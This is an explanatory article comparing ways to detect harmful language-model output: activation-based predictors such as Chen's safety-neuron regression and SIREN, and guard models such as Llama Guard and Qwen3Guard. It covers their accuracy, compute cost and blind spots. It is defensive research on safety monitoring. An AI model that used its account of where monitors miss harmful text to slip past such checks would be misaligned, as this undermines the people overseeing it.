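| What it estimates | Whether this model's answer will be harmful | Whether the request is harmful | Whether the answer is harmful |
| When it can run | After the model processes the prompt | As soon as the prompt arrives | After the model writes the answer |
| Access needed | The model's activations | Text | Text |
| Work for each new model | New answers, labels and regression | None | None |
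| Output | Probability of harm | Label and harm category | Label and harm category |

The predictor most resembles a guard model that reads answers, because its training labels come from a very similar model, the seven-billion-parameter cost model. The cost model's scores define which answers count as harmful, so running it on the finished answers would be 100% accurate by Chen's measure. The predictor agrees with it 79.4% of the time. A developer who chooses the predictor gets the verdict earlier, but about a fifth of the verdicts will differ from the cost model's. A check on the finished answer also judges what the model actually wrote, which matters when the model picks its words at random.

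The predictor requires access to the model's activations. A company that uses another developer's model through a text-only interface can't read the neurons, though it can add a guard model. The model's developer can read them, and refitting the regression for each new model takes much less compute than fine-tuning a guard model. But a guard model, once trained, can screen many different models.

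The harm category is useful when the right response depends on the subject. A service might show a helpline after a message about self-harm and a plain refusal after a request for a weapon, but the predictor's single number doesn't identify the type of harm. Developers can adjust the threshold applied to that number, whereas Mozilla.ai's interface returns no score for Llama Guard. Some guard models do provide scores, since Llorente-Saguer calculated an AUROC for ShieldGemma, which requires a score for every prompt.

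### What each check costs

A language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter to process one token, or about 14 billion operations for a model with seven billion parameters. The predictor's weighted sum over 1,500 neurons takes about 3,000 operations.

Suppose a seven-billion-parameter model receives a 100-token prompt and would write a 300-token answer. Processing the prompt takes 1.4 trillion operations, and writing the answer takes 4.2 trillion. The table adds the computation for each kind of check to these figures, assuming that a guard model writes a four-token verdict and leaving out any instructions in its input. In this example, a guard model that reads the prompt runs before the main model, so the main model does no computation if the system refuses.

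| System | Trillions of operations if it answers | Trillions of operations if it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 5.6 | not applicable |
| With Chen's predictor | 5.6 | 1.4 |
| With a 7-billion-parameter guard model on the prompt | 7.1 | 1.5 |
| With a 1-billion-parameter guard model on the prompt | 5.8 | 0.2 |
| With a 7-billion-parameter guard model on the answer | 11.3 | 11.3 |
| With a 1-billion-parameter guard model on the answer | 6.4 | 6.4 |

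The predictor uses the least compute when the system answers. It halves the total compute compared with a large guard model that reads answers, and saves most of it when the system refuses. It has almost no advantage over a small guard model that reads prompts, which adds about 4% when the system answers and uses less compute than the predictor when the system refuses. Xuan and colleagues object that moderation needs an extra stage with billions of parameters, but Llama Guard 3 now has a version with one billion parameters and Qwen3Guard has one with 0.6 billion.

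The benefit of saving computation through refusals also depends on which prompts the system refuses. In the earlier example with 1,000 ordinary prompts, 204 of the 212 refusals were false, so nearly all the saved computation would have gone into answers that users should have received.

A guard model can add little delay despite its extra computation if it reads the prompt on other hardware while the main model starts its answer. If it has to read the whole answer first, the user waits for both models, unless the system displays text that it may later have to withdraw. Papernotes' figure of less than 0.001 seconds for the predictor covers only the classifier, not the processing of the prompt, and the summary includes no timing for a guard model on the same hardware.

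### Why published scores can't settle which is more accurate

The 2025 version, *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, apparently adds no test against a guard model. Neither its abstract nor Papernotes' summary mentions one.

Scores from other papers can't replace the missing direct comparison, for the same reason that Wang's HarmBench figures can't be compared with Chen's. A guard model that correctly flagged every HarmBench prompt would agree with at most 62% of Chen's labels, and the disagreements would not be mistakes at the guard model's own task.

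Chen and colleagues' scores aren't comparable with those from tests of guard models, even though both use the BeaverTails dataset. Chen and colleagues used only its questions and had their own model write new answers, whereas the guard-model tests use the labels that came with the dataset.

A fair test would give both systems the same prompts, run the guard model once on the prompts and once on the answers, and have people judge which answers were harmful. It would then compare the share of harmful answers each system stopped, with both set to the same rate of false refusals.

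### SIREN

Jiao and colleagues directly compared a detector with guard models, though their detector and task differ from those of Chen and colleagues. Their detector, SIREN (Safeguard with Internal Representation), presented at ACL 2026, classifies a prompt or an answer as harmful or safe from the activations of an ordinary language model whose weights stay unchanged.

They built it in four steps:

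1. They run a labelled text through the model and, in each layer, average every activation over all the tokens. They use both feed-forward activations and the residual stream, so "neuron" has a wider meaning here than in Chen's work.
2. For each layer, they train a linear probe to predict the text's label. The training penalizes the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes many of them towards zero.
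3. They rank the neurons in each layer by absolute weight and keep the smallest set that accounts for a chosen share of the total, usually 60% to 90%. These are SIREN's "safety neurons".
4. They multiply the selected activations by a weight for their layer, join them into one list, and train a small neural network on the list.

The weight for layer l is

α = (f − f_min) / (f_max − f_min),

where f is the F1 score of that layer's probe on validation data, and f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest scores of any layer. The best layer gets a weight of 1 and the worst gets 0, which removes it.

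Jiao and colleagues trained SIREN on four general-purpose models and compared each version with an existing guard model fine-tuned from the same starting model. This controls for the size and quality of the underlying model. They used Llama Guard 3 for the two Llama models and Qwen3Guard for the two Qwen models. Each entry gives SIREN's F1 score first, then the guard model's. Each score is the average of the F1 for harmful texts and the F1 for safe texts, so the more common class doesn't dominate.

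| Benchmark | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 81.6 / 82.0 | 80.0 / 63.3 | 83.5 / 84.9 | 83.1 / 72.2 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 91.3 / 75.9 | 92.9 / 67.5 | 91.2 / 78.3 | 92.0 / 85.3 |
| Aegis | 82.4 / 78.8 | 82.1 / 59.5 | 82.9 / 78.2 | 82.9 / 67.1 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 82.1 / 82.0 | 82.7 / 72.6 | 83.4 / 82.5 | 82.9 / 78.0 |
| WildGuard | 86.5 / 89.1 | 86.5 / 78.6 | 88.3 / 90.6 | 86.7 / 81.3 |
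| SafeRLHF | 91.6 / 86.9 | 92.0 / 83.3 | 93.2 / 89.2 | 92.5 / 86.2 |
| BeaverTails | 83.5 / 77.1 | 83.7 / 70.0 | 84.3 / 80.1 | 83.8 / 68.8 |
| Average | 85.6 / 81.7 | 85.7 / 70.7 | 86.7 / 83.4 | 86.3 / 77.0 |

SIREN scores higher in 24 of the 28 comparisons. Qwen3Guard scores higher in the other four, which use ToxicChat and WildGuard. SIREN's average lead is 9.3 to 15 points over Llama Guard 3 but only 3.3 to 3.9 points over Qwen3Guard.

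Some of this lead probably comes from the training data. Jiao and colleagues trained SIREN on 236,528 examples from the training portions of the same seven benchmarks, so it could learn how each dataset defines harm, but they used the guard models as released. On BeaverTails, the smaller Llama Guard 3 was correct for 90% of the texts it flagged but caught only 54% of the harmful ones. Jiao and colleagues treat such uneven results as a weakness of guard models, but a narrower definition of harm would also produce them. Fine-tuning Llama Guard on the same examples would have shown how much of SIREN's lead remained.

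They trained SIREN on the guard models' own activations. The average rose from 77.0 to 87.1 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 and from 83.4 to 87.6 for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard. The activations therefore contain information that the guard models don't use in their written verdicts, or at least don't use in a way that improves their scores on these benchmarks.

The Think benchmark, which was outside the training data, gives better evidence. It contains reasoning that three language models wrote in response to harmful prompts, and people labelled the reasoning for safety violations. Qwen3Guard's developers created the benchmark, so it is unlikely to favour SIREN. SIREN outperformed the guard models on the output of all three language models, with an average lead of 11.2 points for the 8-billion-parameter pair.

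SIREN can also monitor an answer as the model writes it, by averaging the activations up to the latest token. On Think, it caught more harmful text than Qwen3Guard-Stream, a version of Qwen3Guard made for this purpose. The comparison measured only how much of the unsafe reasoning each system caught, so it doesn't show how often either would interrupt harmless text.

### SIREN's size and running cost

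Jiao and colleagues trained SIREN's 14 million parameters for Qwen3-4B in six hours on one A100 graphics processor. Full fine-tuning would adjust about 250 times as many parameters. SIREN therefore takes little compute to train, but running it takes more than a standalone 14-million-parameter detector would, because it needs the activations of the whole model.

If SIREN reads the model that is already answering the user, that model has already computed the activations, so only the small network adds computation. SIREN can also run on a separate model, where it can screen text from any source, like an ordinary guard model, and doesn't have to be retrained when the answering model changes. However, the separate model then has to process the text as well.

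For that second case, Jiao and colleagues estimate that a guard model needs about four times as many operations as SIREN. They assume a 128-token input and a four-token verdict, with four passes for the guard model and one for SIREN. However, their formula treats every pass as needing roughly as many operations as processing a single token. The first pass actually processes all 128 input tokens, for SIREN and the guard model alike, and the guard model's three further passes process one token each. The guard model therefore processes 131 tokens to SIREN's 128, which takes only about 2% more operations. The gap in waiting time could be closer to fourfold, since each pass has to load the model's weights again, but Jiao and colleagues did not report measured times.

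### Two kinds of "safety neuron"

SIREN's results support reading internal activations to detect harm, but they don't support Chen and colleagues' way of choosing neurons, which might select few of the same neurons. Jiao and colleagues choose neurons that help predict a label, so they need labelled texts but only one model. Chen and colleagues need a second model but no harm labels, because they choose neurons that safety training changed.

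Selecting neurons also added little to SIREN's accuracy. With every neuron included, the average F1 was 84.9 for Qwen3-0.6B and 85.7 for Llama-3.2-1B, compared with 85.6 and 85.8 at the best selection settings. A very small selection did worse, at 82.6 and 81.1. Chen and colleagues similarly found, using random neurons, that the choice of neurons mattered less once the regression had enough inputs.

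Combining layers seems to matter more. On Qwen3-4B, the best single-layer probe had an F1 of about 79, below Qwen3Guard's 83.4, and the full system scored roughly 8 points higher than the probe. The full system also uses a neural network instead of a linear probe, so the extra layers may not account for all of the gain.

Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues argue in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction* (EACL 2026) that one layer can be enough to separate safe from unsafe concepts. Their method finds the layer where the two are easiest to separate and trains a linear classifier there, without changing the model. They tested it on safety classification, toxicity and prompt injection (instructions hidden in a model's input), and in 16 languages besides English. They conclude that monitoring activations is significantly more robust than conventional guardrails.

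Like SIREN, their classifier judges content, so its results don't show how well it would predict whether a model's answer will be harmful. To test which way of choosing neurons works better for Chen's task, a researcher could keep Chen's prompts and labels and select one set of neurons by change score and another with SIREN's sparse probes. The researcher could then fit a regression to each set and compare the two on new prompts.
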